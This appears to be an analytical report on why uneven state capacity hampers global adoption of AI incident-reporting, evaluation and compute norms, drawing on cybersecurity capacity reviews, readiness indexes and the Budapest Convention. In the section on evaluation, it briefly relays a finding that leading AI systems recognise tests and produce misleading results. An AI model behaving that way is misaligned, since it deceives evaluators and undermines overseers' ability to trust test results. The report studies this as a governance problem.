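# Uneven state capacity as an obstacle to global adoption of AI safety norms

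## What state capacity is, and what three AI safety norms ask of a state

AI safety norms are shared expectations, binding or voluntary, about how governments and developers should limit harm from artificial intelligence. Three come up often in international discussion. Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. AI evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Compute norms are rules about the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A government can endorse all three by signing a declaration, but carrying them out takes staff, money and enforceable law, and governments vary widely in how much of each they have.

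The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found in its first assessment that few governments have people with the skills to judge how the most powerful models behave, and that many rich countries lack them too.

Governments have faced this problem before in cybersecurity. For about two decades, richer states and international bodies have paid for cyber capacity building, which helps other states develop cybersecurity laws, institutions, skills and technology. They have helped draft cybercrime statutes, trained prosecutors and set up national incident response teams, which receive reports of cyber incidents and help victims recover. AI norms are too new to have a comparable record, so cybersecurity offers the closest evidence of what a state with few resources does after agreeing to a technical norm it did not design.

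### What state capacity consists of

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines it more exactly as the strength of the causal link between the policy a government adopts and the outcome it wants. If two governments pass the same incident-reporting law, more companies will report in the state with higher capacity. The strength of the link depends on three resources: the state's revenue, the quality of its officials, and its information about the society it governs. With these, a state can punish, reward or persuade more effectively.

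Nobody can therefore measure capacity itself, because nobody can observe a causal link directly. Many researchers infer capacity from good results, such as low violence or high tax compliance, but then they cannot use it to explain those results without circular reasoning. Lindvall and Teorell recommend measuring the resources instead. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) adds a second reason to distrust results, because a state may fail to achieve something either because it cannot or because its leaders chose not to try.

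For norms that bind companies, legal authority and power to enforce belong on the list as well. That makes five parts, each of which an outsider can check:

- Legal authority: a law or regulation lets a named agency demand information, inspect premises or impose a fine.
- Staff: people with the right skills hold posts in that agency, and stay in them.
- Money: the agency has a budget line that outlasts any foreign project.
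- Information: officials know which organisations build, host or use the systems in question.
- Power to enforce: companies expect a penalty if they ignore the agency, preferably because someone has already paid one.

Lindvall and Teorell propose building an index by multiplying resources together, since plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another. Suppose each of the five parts gets a score from 0 to 1. A state with 0.9 on four parts and 0.1 on information averages 0.74, but its product is only about 0.07. A state with 0.6 on all five parts averages 0.60, but its product is slightly higher, at about 0.08. This example simplifies how real governments work, and Lindvall and Teorell had three resources in mind rather than five. Still, a country with a good law and a well-funded agency will get little out of either if it doesn't know which firms deploy AI on its territory.

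A low-capacity state lacks much of this ability in the field under discussion. It need not be poor, or weak in every field. Hanson and Sigman, who build a single index from extractive, coercive and administrative capacity, acknowledge that capabilities can vary a great deal between sectors of one government. According to the UN panel, some rich countries have little capacity to test frontier models.

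### Institutions that look right

Capacity building is much older than its cyber branch, and its record is poor. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock used three sets of governance ratings to sort 102 historically developing countries by state capability. Eight had strong capability by 2012, most of them small, like Singapore and the Bahamas. Forty-nine had weak or very weak capability, and in 36 of those it had been declining. If trends continued, only 13 of the 102 would have strong capability by 2100. The ratings are crude, and the compilers of one set rescale it every year, so a falling score may just mean that other countries improved faster. But even if capability stayed flat, neglect would not explain it, because spending on government capability came to between $40 and $50 billion in the 1980s.

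An international convention requires post offices to return an undeliverable foreign letter within thirty days. Researchers sent ten letters with wrong addresses to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within ninety days. Twenty-five countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time, and the poorest quarter of countries returned fewer than one in ten on average. Every post office was under the same rule, so differences in policy cannot explain the variation.

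Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, in their earlier paper *Looking Like a State* (2012), argue that states go on adopting rules they cannot apply because of isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the visible form of an institution that works elsewhere without gaining its function. The metaphor comes from biology, where, for example, the non-venomous scarlet kingsnake has coloured bands like those of the venomous coral snake. Donors and rating bodies can quickly verify that a law exists or that an agency has a building, and they reward these forms, so a ministry can keep its funding and reputation by producing them.

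Mozambique's public finances show the gap between formal rules and practice. Its budget system ranked above those of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the donors' standard assessment. When Andrews assessed the two separately, the rules earned a B and practice a C. The budget documents were exemplary, but information about how ministries spent the money was poor, internal audit was weak, and some of the most powerful state companies barely reported at all. Ministers won praise abroad for the reform, while officials in the spending ministries complained that the new laws required management skills they lacked.

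Mimicry often goes together with premature load bearing, which means giving an institution tasks before it can carry them out. Afghanistan set up a land survey department in 1963 with American money. By 1977 its surveyors had covered about 45 percent of landowners and a fifth of the arable land, but the department had issued no title deeds when revolution interrupted the work. Decades later, the national development strategy promised to start registering land nationwide by the end of 2008. Government revenue at the time, including aid, was about $105 per person, a fifth of what American governments collected per person in 1902 at constant prices. On this account, such failures do lasting damage because officials and citizens stop believing that the reform is possible.

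Overloading also happens gradually. In customs data from Kenya and Pakistan, the rate officers actually collected rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached roughly 60 percent, then stopped rising. Further increases only made evasion more profitable. Enforcement of a strict rule on AI chips could reach a similar limit, since largely the same customs officers would enforce it and chips are worth far more per kilo.

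Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying works when a problem has a universal technical answer, as with vaccines, but think it fails when large numbers of front-line workers have to use their own judgement, as teachers and police officers do. AI evaluation may be closer to the vaccine case, since a small group of specialists might do most of the work. Incident reporting looks harder by this reasoning, because it depends on staff in hospitals, banks and local offices noticing that something went wrong and choosing to report it.

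### A four-step ladder

Andrews and colleagues trace programmes along a chain from inputs to activities to outputs to outcomes, and complain that funders judge them at the near end. For norms, a ladder of four steps does the same job:

1. Document adopted. The government signs the declaration, publishes the strategy or passes the law.
2. Institution staffed. A named office has a budget and people in post.
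3. Officials act differently. They investigate a report, refuse a licence or run a test that they would not have run before.
4. Harm falls. Fewer people suffer the damage that the norm is meant to prevent.

The first two steps are outputs, the things a project delivers, and the third is behaviour change. A workshop that trains two hundred officials leaves a country on step two at best until some of them do something new. The fourth step matters most but is very hard to document. Recorded incidents usually rise when a reporting system starts to work, so a higher count may be good news, and harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the government. For most norms, step three is the highest step for which convincing evidence is likely. Maturity models, such as the one Oxford researchers built for cybersecurity, rate a country's institutions in stages from beginner to advanced, whereas the ladder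 follows a single norm into practice.

Many states have only just taken the first step on AI, which is to write a policy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji 2026) counts about 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, mostly non-binding guidance. Bills were pending in Nigeria and Kenya. The Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examine provides for risk assessment but does not sort systems into levels of risk, and they judge its technical requirements too thin to be effective. Critics of the Kenyan bill point to weak enforcement. Okolo and Raji also relay a worry that countries will adopt rules on the European model without comparable means of enforcing them, which would be a form of mimicry. It is too early to call any of this failure, since a country has to write its rules before it can staff an office to carry them out.

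### What each norm requires of a government

A government that wants incident reports must decide in law what counts as an incident, who has to report it and how quickly. Several jurisdictions, including the European Union, have already written such duties into law. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests a deadline of about 72 hours and a list of critical incidents that includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. Officials then have to receive the reports, tell the serious ones from the trivial, protect commercial secrets, contact the developer and warn others who use the same system. For most governments the developer is a foreign company, so the state also needs some leverage over it, or a partner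 government that has some.

A government that evaluates AI models needs access to them, specialists who can design tests and interpret the results, computing power to run the tests, and authority to act when a model does badly. The UN panel reports that institutions for independent assessment are still at a very early stage. It also reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results, which makes a clean result hard to interpret even for a well-funded institute. Under a lighter version of the norm, a ministry could read others' evaluations and test only what is particular to its own country, such as how a model behaves in local languages.

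Compute norms include export licences for advanced chips, checks by data-centre operators on their customers, and thresholds above which a developer must report a training run. To apply them, a government needs customs officers who can recognise a controlled chip, company registers that reveal real owners, a record of the data centres on its territory, and penalties large enough to matter to rich firms. Most low-capacity states would have few large data centres to supervise. The panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. A small state is more likely to be involved because chips and shell companies pass through it.

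### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Whether one state's failure matters much to the others depends on how their efforts combine. Protection from a danger that crosses borders is a public good: one country can enjoy it without leaving less for the rest. Economists long assumed that the supply of such a good is simply the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. If three countries contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the total available, *X*, may be

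- *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ for a summation good,
- min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) for a weakest-link good,
- max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) for a best-shot good.

Hirshleifer illustrates a weakest-link good with a low-lying island where each resident builds the dyke along his own stretch of shore, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applies the same distinctions to states in *Why cooperate?*, where weakest-link goods depend on the states that contribute least. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one capable country can do it for everybody. The research group AI Impacts (2016), summarising Barrett's scheme, noted that at least one country probably has enough reason to do so alone.

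Suppose country A contributes 10 units of effort, country B contributes 6, and country C contributes 1. A donor has 3 extra units to allocate.

| Contributions (A, B, C) | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 1 | 17 | 1 | 10 |
| 10, 6, 4 (the 3 units go to C) | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 13, 6, 1 (the 3 units go to A) | 20 | 1 | 13 |

With a summation good, it doesn't matter who gets the help. With a weakest-link good, only help to C increases the shared benefit. With a best-shot good, help to C does not increase the shared benefit, though C may want it for its own reasons.

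Smallpox eradication is the standard real example of a weakest-link problem, because the virus had to disappear from every country. Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate it, so success depended on help from others. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that raising the money was difficult even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. This gives reason to doubt that self-interest will lead rich states to fund AI capacity abroad.

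One hypothesis is that incident reporting, AI evaluation and compute norms each fit one of these types. Incident reporting looks like summation. Each report adds to a common stock of knowledge about how systems fail, and if one country doesn't report, the others lose only what it would have added. Evaluation looks like a best shot, because companies release the same model across the world, and one competent test can inform every government if the tester shares the result. Compute rules look like a weakest link, because smugglers need only one port with lax controls.

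All three matches are open to doubt. An incident that nobody reports in one country might be the early warning of a failure everywhere, which would make reporting more like a weakest-link good. A test in English may miss how a model behaves in Amharic, so evaluation is partly a summation good. Reliance on the best shot also leaves most states dependent on a few. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that use it can confine cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. For compute, the weakest link probably matters only among some countries, since a port with no buyers and no freight links has little effect. Barrett's other types include mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by holding back, and an agreement not to train certain models would fit better there.

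If the matches hold, a small state could skip building a national evaluation institute without much loss to anyone else, provided it can see other countries' results. Foreign donors would do better to fund its customs service first. The hypothesis would be weakened if chips did not move toward lax jurisdictions, or if governments with strong institutes kept their findings to themselves. Researchers could test part of it in cybersecurity, where incident response teams pool reports much as AI authorities would, and criminals look for countries with weak courts.

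### Unable or unwilling

*On Compliance* (1993), by the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gives one of the two standard explanations for why governments fail to keep their agreements. It argues that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that breaches come mostly from ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. On this view, the main remedies are help, clearer rules and patient discussion, and sanctions play a minor role.

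The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high rates of compliance prove little, because states tend to sign agreements that require only small departures from what they would have done anyway. An agreement that requires larger departures gives its members more to gain from cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. On this view, a government that ignores a demanding norm may be capable of following it.

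The dispute matters for AI because the remedies differ. Training and equipment are wasted on a government that does not want to act, and penalties are pointless or cruel against one that cannot. Several observations would help to distinguish unwillingness from incapacity. If outsiders supply staff and equipment while the incentives stay the same, and officials begin to act, incapacity was the obstacle. If the equipment goes unused, incapacity probably was not the obstacle. If penalties for non-compliance rise with no new resources and the government then complies, it was already able to. The state's performance on similarly difficult tasks that its leaders care about is also evidence. For example, a government that monitors its citizens' phones with some skill probably has technicians who could log AI incidents. When a donor stops funding an institution, a government that wanted it will usually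 try to find money for the salaries.

All of these tests are confounded. Assistance often comes with diplomatic pressure, and donors prefer to work with governments that ask for help, so a successful project may mainly show that the recipient was already willing.

The type of shared good also helps show whether a state that falls short is unable or unwilling. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer ran laboratory games and found, as theory predicts, that free riding is least with weakest-link goods and greatest with best-shot goods. If dykes protect an island and my neighbours have built theirs, a gap in mine floods me too. A state that wants a weakest-link good and still falls short is therefore more likely to be unable than unwilling. But the players in a laboratory all want the prize, and states may not. A government whose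 traders profit from re-exporting chips sees no such danger to itself, so its lax port tells an observer little about the capacity of its customs service.

Telling incapacity from unwillingness also depends on whose will is in question. In Rajasthan, in northern India, researchers worked with the officer in formal command of the police to test several reforms. For some of them, including changes to how the force scheduled its staff, the stations assigned to adopt the reform behaved no differently from the others. The head of the police was willing, but the people under him did not carry out the changes. Officials in the capital would see this as incapacity, though within the stations it looks much more like refusal.

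## National capacity reviews in cybersecurity and AI

Judging why a government failed to carry out a norm requires knowing what capacity it had. In cybersecurity, the usual method is a national capacity review, in which outside researchers and local officials rate a country's institutions together. The most widely used instrument is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM), which the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford published in 2014 and has revised several times. The GCSCC's running list, *CMM Reviews Around the World*, included more than 140 reviews in over 96 nations by June 2025. Partners such as the World Bank and the Organization of American States carried out many of them.

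### How a review works

The model divides a country's cybersecurity into five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, education and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Each dimension contains several factors, such as incident response, and each factor contains aspects that reviewers rate one at a time. The 2021 edition has 62 aspects, according to GCSCC's *Research Using Data Underpinning the CMM*. For every aspect there are indicators at five stages, which GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Review Republic of Kosovo* (2020) defines roughly as follows:

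1. Start-up: nothing exists yet, or people have only begun to discuss it.
2. Formative: some activity has begun and there is evidence of it, though it may be disorganised or simply new.
3. Established: the elements are in place and working, but nobody has thought much about how to divide resources among them.
4. Strategic: the country has chosen which elements matter most in its circumstances.
5. Dynamic: the country can change those choices quickly when threats change.

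A country reaches a stage only if local participants can produce evidence for every indicator at that stage. This rule makes it harder for countries to overstate their capacity, but it also means that a country can improve for years without its rating changing.

*Reviewing cybersecurity capacity in a COVID-19 environment* (Bagui, Boorman and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A government agency invites the centre or one of its partners and acts as host. Researchers read the country's laws, strategies and other documents. The host invites people from ministries, the police, the courts, banks, telecoms companies, universities and civil society. A small team then visits for three or four days and holds about ten group sessions, each on one or two dimensions, so that at least two groups discuss every dimension. The moderator encourages participants to defend or criticise one another's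 accounts, rather than putting each question to every person in turn. Nobody may reveal afterwards who said what.

The researchers check what they heard against documents, rate each aspect and draft recommendations. Oxford's technical board reviews the draft, the government comments on it, and the two agree on a final text. The government decides whether to publish. Creese, Dutton and colleagues write in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building* that this stage often added as much as a year, and that only three governments in their sample wanted to keep their reviews private. The centre's list nevertheless has no link to a report for many of the countries it names.

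Government agreement lets officials correct mistakes and makes them more likely to use a report, but it also gives a ministry a say in its own rating. The effect on scores is unclear, because a ministry might want a flattering rating or a low one that helps it ask for money. GCSCC itself reports that after Somalia's 2021 review, the government could show the assessment to partners such as the World Bank, which helped direct development funds to the gaps that reviewers had identified.

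Bagui and colleagues also summarise an independent evaluation from February 2020, whose respondents represented reviewed countries and had taken part in the reviews. They called the reviews a foundation for national strategies and said that cybersecurity funding often rose afterwards. The evaluation had no comparison group of countries that had not been reviewed. Funding is also only an input, and the summary does not cover what officials did differently with the money.

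### What the scores of 73 countries show

Creese and colleagues, all affiliated with the Oxford centre, used the accumulated reviews of 73 countries to examine whether higher ratings are associated with better experiences for internet users. Researchers had reviewed 42 of the countries between 2015 and 2020, mostly through visits, and the Organization of American States had covered the other 31, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, by questionnaire. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published a version of the study in 2021.

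Each country's score is the average of its ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean score was 1.67, about a sixth of the way up the scale. Fifty-eight of the 73 countries scored below 2, the formative stage, and the highest score was 3.28. Only 11 of the countries were high-income, so the mean should not be read as a world average. Countries that scored high on one of the five dimensions tended to score high on the others, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88. The dimensions may develop together, or reviewers may form a general impression of a country that affects every rating.

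The next step was to compare the scores with six outcomes, holding constant income per head, the number of internet users and the share of the population online.

| Outcome | Countries with data | Difference that goes with one more stage | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed software, percent of all installed | 40 | 18.0 points lower | Yes |
| Computers that met malware, percent | 41 | 5.0 points lower | No |
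| Individuals' use of digital technology, scale of 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Business use, same scale | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government use, same scale | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |
| Citizens' voice and accountability, in standard deviations | 73 | 0.56 higher | Yes |

Piracy matters for security because unlicensed software often misses its updates. A difference of 18 points is large when the average country in the sample had 69 percent unlicensed software. But a move of one stage is also large, about twice the standard deviation of the scores. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 6.5, so any difference between about 5 and 31 points is plausible.

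Malware encounters are the closest measure of actual harm, but the study cannot establish a link there. The same calculation gives a range from 15 points fewer to 5 points more. Creese and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data and stress that the relationship runs in the expected direction. The figures also come only from computers that run Microsoft's security products, so they exclude machines with pirated software, which are probably the worst protected.

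Even the strong results cannot show that capacity caused the gain, because each country appears only once. Suppose country A scores 2.5 and has little piracy, while country B scores 1.5 and has a lot. A's institutions may have reduced piracy, but A may also have courts that enforce contracts in general, which would both lower piracy and raise its legal rating. Causation may also run the other way, if companies that pay for software press the government for better security law. Controlling for income removes only one such explanation. The path models that Creese and colleagues ran as a second check don't resolve this, because the researchers choose the direction of the arrows in advance.

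The result for voice and accountability calls for particular caution, because it seems unlikely that a better cybersecurity agency would give citizens half a standard deviation more political voice. A likelier explanation is that the maturity model counts legal protection of free expression as part of capacity, as Creese and colleagues acknowledge, so the score and the outcome overlap. A stronger test would follow the same countries over time and compare those that received help with cyber capacity building with those that did not. It would also need to measure the help itself, because the score describes how mature a country's institutions are, regardless of who built them.

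### How much income matters

The study's other half asks what explains the scores. With *income* as output per head in dollars and *users* as the number of people online, the fitted equation is approximately

score = −1.93 + 0.22 × ln(income) + 0.11 × ln(users).

Its term for the share of people online rounds to zero. Because it uses the logarithm of income, equal percentage changes in income change the predicted score by equal amounts. If income doubles, the predicted score rises by 0.22 × ln 2, or about 0.15 of a stage.

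Creese and colleagues overstate the effect of wealth a hundredfold when they write that a 1 percent rise in wealth would raise the score by 0.22. The correct figure is 0.22 × ln 1.01, or about 0.002. A country would have to multiply its income by 2.7 to gain 0.22, and by about 94 to gain a full stage.

At 5 percent annual growth, a country's income per head doubles in about 14 years, and the country could expect to gain only 0.15 stages from that growth alone. The predicted gap between the poorest country in the sample, with about $400 per head, and the richest, with about $79,000, is much larger, at 1.2 stages. Income alone accounts for 44 percent of the variation in scores. The equation only describes differences between countries, though, and cannot predict what would happen in any one of them.

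### Kosovo and Uganda after their reviews

Kosovo is one of the better places to see what follows a review, because the Oxford centre returned after its first one in February 2015. At that time, plans for a national cybersecurity strategy were at an early stage. By September 2016, according to GCSCC's *Kosovo* (2016), the government had adopted a strategy for 2016 to 2019, created a National Cybersecurity Council that met every quarter and established a national incident response team, KOS-CERT. The centre wrote that many of these steps drew on its recommendations.

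Kosovo's capacity review probably influenced some of the government's later decisions, but the government did not follow all of its advice. The reviewers had suggested that the Ministry of Economic Development was well placed to lead the strategy, and the government gave the job to the Ministry of Internal Affairs. An EU-funded project paid for help with drafting the strategy, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe supported its monitoring. Kosovo was also bringing its laws into line with those of the European Union, which gave it a strong motive to accept outside help. Nobody can isolate the review's effect from these other influences.

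The second review took place in July 2019, and GCSCC compared 20 factors across the two visits. National strategy and incident response had each gone up a full step. Six other factors showed smaller gains, 11 showed no notable progress, and one had no equivalent in the later version of the model. The World Bank's *Kosovo has undertaken critical steps in cybersecurity* (2020) reported that the country had improved in many areas, which is fair for eight of the 19 comparable factors but omits the 11 without notable progress. Protection of critical infrastructure and crisis management were still at the start-up stage.

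The details behind the two best results are less encouraging. KOS-CERT had two staff and no explicit mandate, and it received few incident reports. A separate response team in the security forces had shrunk from three people to one, though its plan called for 15. In February 2019 Kosovo enacted a data protection law modelled on the EU's that allowed fines, but the agency in charge had not carried out a compliance inspection for three years because it lacked money and staff.

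Kosovo has since adopted another strategy, for 2023 to 2027, whose implementation Dumani (2026) examines, and a law that provides for a national Cyber Security Agency. In April 2024, nine years after the first review, Periskopi's *Kosovo soon with Cyber Security Agency* reported that the agency was not yet functional. In *Road to Resilience*, security researchers at the Kosovar think tank QKSS welcomed the agency's creation and warned that it would need support as it started work. Responsibility for cybersecurity is now moving to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Administration. In *Kosovo advances planning for stronger cybersecurity resilience*, Luxembourg's development agency, LuxDev, expects work on yet another strategy to start in early 2027. Reorganisation may help, but each move also means that new officials have to learn the subject.

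Uganda's record is harder to follow. The Oxford centre reviewed the country in 2015, and the National Information Technology Authority invited a reassessment for April 2020. Because of the pandemic, the researchers moved the sessions online, spread them over three weeks and cut the groups from 10 to 15 people to around five. Attendance was still lower than expected, since participants had to connect from home and few homes had internet access. Poor connections cut people off mid-discussion, and Bagui and colleagues concede that they may have missed important information. Ratings from such a review are based on fewer people, and only on those who could get online.

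The centre's list links to a report on Uganda's 2015 review but not its 2020 one, so outsiders cannot compare the two reviews factor by factor as they can for Kosovo. The strategy that followed, the Government of Uganda's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024), is public. It covers 2022 to 2026 and sets goals in six areas, with an implementation matrix. The government had reason to act, because in October 2020 hackers used about 2,000 mobile SIM cards to get into the country's mobile money network and stole at least $3.2 million.

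The strategy's list of abbreviations still describes its 2016 predecessor as a draft. Uganda therefore seems to have gone about six years without finishing the first document, which is slow even for the model's lowest stage. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites case studies of the model in Uganda that found national progress running ahead of implementation on the ground. Only staffing records, budgets or case files could show whether the 2022 strategy has fared better.

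### Households that the reviews do not reach

Albayaydh and Flechais, who are both at Oxford and have both conducted these reviews, make a different objection. A review gathers people who can speak for institutions, so its scores describe institutions. They argue that a country can score well while people at home gain little protection, and they call this the last-mile governance gap.

The main evidence comes from earlier interviews and other fieldwork on smart-home devices in Jordan, such as internet-connected cameras and voice assistants. Household members and visitors often did not know that a device was recording them, and those who did had no practical way to find out what it collected or to complain. Whoever had bought the device and set it up usually controlled it, while children, relatives and domestic workers had little say. Jordan has a data protection law, and having one would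 count in the country's favour in a review.

In China, researchers interviewed 26 migrant domestic workers and five staff at recruitment agencies. They found that data protection law did not correct the imbalance between workers and employers, partly because the workers could not use it. In Kenya, people who used smart-home devices or considered buying them complained about cost and the lack of guidance.

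Albayaydh and Flechais read 15 published Oxford-model reports on 14 countries, from Bhutan to Switzerland. Fourteen reports clearly described users who did not understand the risks or their rights, and the fifteenth did so in part. Twelve described official reporting channels that people rarely used or could not easily find. In the Gambia, participants doubted that a regulator's hotline was the right place to report. Even Swiss users might struggle to find the correct authority. No report broke down its findings by whether people control the devices in their home or only live with them.

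That last result was close to certain from the start, because the method does not include household interviews. The other results are mixed. If 14 of 15 reports discuss the awareness problem, the reviewers noticed a good part of the gap, and it disappeared only when they converted their findings into stages. A donor who looked only at the chart of ratings would miss the Gambian hotline, which the full reports describe.

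The critique has considerable limits, and Albayaydh and Flechais state most of them. The fieldwork covers one country and was not designed to test the maturity model, and four of the seven source studies are their own. They chose the 15 reports deliberately from more than 20, used an AI tool for the first round of coding and checked the results themselves, without an independent second coder. They also report nine clear cases of problems with cost or access, but their country-by-country results add up to seven, a discrepancy they do not mention.

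They also do not know whether the gap narrows as national institutions mature. To find out, they propose adding a short household survey to future reviews, asking, for example, whether people can name one right they have and one place to report a concern. They also propose a test in which someone tries to lodge a complaint. This would be cheap compared with most capacity projects and, for incident reporting, more informative than confirming that a hotline exists.

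### The same method applied to AI

Organisations that measure countries' readiness for AI take much the same approach. They rate the state's institutions, combine the ratings and treat the total as a guide to how well the country is doing. The Oxford centre (GCSCC) has also moved in this direction. Its website index, *All Pages*, lists trials in Mongolia and Cyprus of a metric for national readiness in AI cybersecurity.

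The closest equivalent to an Oxford review is the Readiness Assessment Methodology of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It helps governments apply the agency's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like an Oxford review, it covers five dimensions (legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical) and relies on work with the government and national consultations. It produces a country report with recommendations. The assessment can help a ministry decide where to begin, but like a maturity review, it comes before the work and is not evidence that the work has been done.

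Oxford Insights, a consultancy separate from the university, ranks countries from a distance in its Government AI Readiness Index, where sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region. Albayaydh and Flechais report this result and add that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development traces part of the region's low score to infrastructure and data governance rather than a shortage of strategies. A government can write an AI strategy with a few officials and a consultant, but to carry it out it needs electricity, usable records and staff who stay in their posts.

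*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens after governments put AI commitments in writing. It rates 135 countries on how their governments protect people from harm by AI, using more than 68,000 data points that researchers in every region collected for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. Some 126 of the governments had made a commitment of some kind, but the average score was about 35 out of 100.

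Adams and colleagues looked separately for signs that governments were applying their frameworks, meaning laws, policies and strategies. They found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a country had an active framework in one of the policy areas under review. In the Global South, broadly the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the figure was 45 percent. Of the cases there, 22 percent involved binding rules, compared with 58 percent in the Global North.

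Governments favour the easier areas. AI literacy programmes were active in 106 countries, while 39 countries protected workers and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. Fewer than one government in five required disclosure of its own algorithmic systems. Isomorphic mimicry could explain this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty, since AI courses cost less than inspectors and provoke less opposition.

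Researchers can record only the evidence they find, so the 55 percent may understate the activity of governments that publish little. But the share of frameworks that have changed what officials do may be well below 55 percent. The signs of follow-through that Adams and colleagues collected include an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring arrangements. These all belong to the second step of the ladder, and none of them shows that an official has refused a purchase or investigated a complaint.

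Two people who wrote forewords to the index disagree about why the gap exists. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, attributes low implementation scores to limits on infrastructure, finance, technical skill and bargaining power, and warns against reading them as a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, does not think limited capacity explains the shortage of binding rules. He points out that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. He thinks poorer countries instead lack leverage, because they depend on models, infrastructure and capital that others control.

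Peru's law shows that drafting is not the obstacle everywhere, though enforcing the law will be a separate test. The North's lead in binding rules also owes a lot to the EU AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states and accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the previous edition of the index. Much of that lead may therefore reflect membership of a bloc that legislates together, more than what each national government could have managed alone.

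A low score on the index does not show whether a state is unable or unwilling, because the index combines the two by design. It includes protection of rights and deducts points from governments that deploy AI systems with unacceptable risks, so a state that uses AI against its own citizens may score poorly even if it has plenty of capacity.

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a narrower assessment that covers the norms on incident reporting and evaluation. The report, from a China-based international organisation, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near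 misses. The sample is small and, according to the report, should not serve as a ranking. Still, as in Kosovo, the institutions came before the work they were set up to do.

AI readiness indexes disagree, which makes it hard to sum up a country's readiness in a single number. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading indexes in which the average correlation was only 33 to 47 percent. If the correlation is 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, a country that beats 90 percent of others on one index would be expected to beat only about 70 percent on another. Cybersecurity measures agree much better. In the study by Creese and colleagues, the Oxford scores correlated at between 0.67 and 0.82 with three other indicators.

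According to the comparison, part of the disagreement comes from national averages that hide large differences within countries. Different definitions probably matter as much. An index of how ready a government is to use AI and an index of how well it protects people from AI can rank the same country very differently without either being wrong. If a donor picks recipients by rank, the choice therefore depends partly on which index the donor uses. Separate findings, such as whether an oversight body exists and has a budget, are more useful for choosing recipients, and someone in the country can check them.

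## Cybercrime laws and courts under the Budapest Convention programmes

Countries have received outside help with cybercrime law since about 2005, and police files and court judgments show effects of that help that a readiness score misses. Most of the help is based on the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention after the city where it opened for signature in November 2001. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the treaty with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Any other state may ask to join. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), 82 states were parties by July 2026.

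### What the Convention requires

Each party to the Budapest Convention must make certain acts crimes in its own law, including breaking into a computer system, intercepting private data, damaging data, disrupting a system, computer fraud and forgery, and distributing images of child sexual abuse. Its law must also make accomplices and companies liable.

Police and prosecutors also need legal powers to secure electronic evidence. They must be able to order a company to preserve data it might otherwise delete and to hand over stored records. They must also be able to search and seize computers, collect traffic data in real time, and intercept the content of messages. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, so detectives can use them in a murder case. Article 15 of the Convention makes all of them subject to human rights safeguards.

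Finally, each party runs a contact point that answers other parties at any hour. *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2020), the Council of Europe's collection of examples from member governments, describes a case in which speed mattered. In February 2019 British investigators wanted traffic records that Spanish internet companies keep for no more than two days. The Spanish contact point repeated the preservation request every other day so that the records would still exist when the formal request for evidence arrived.

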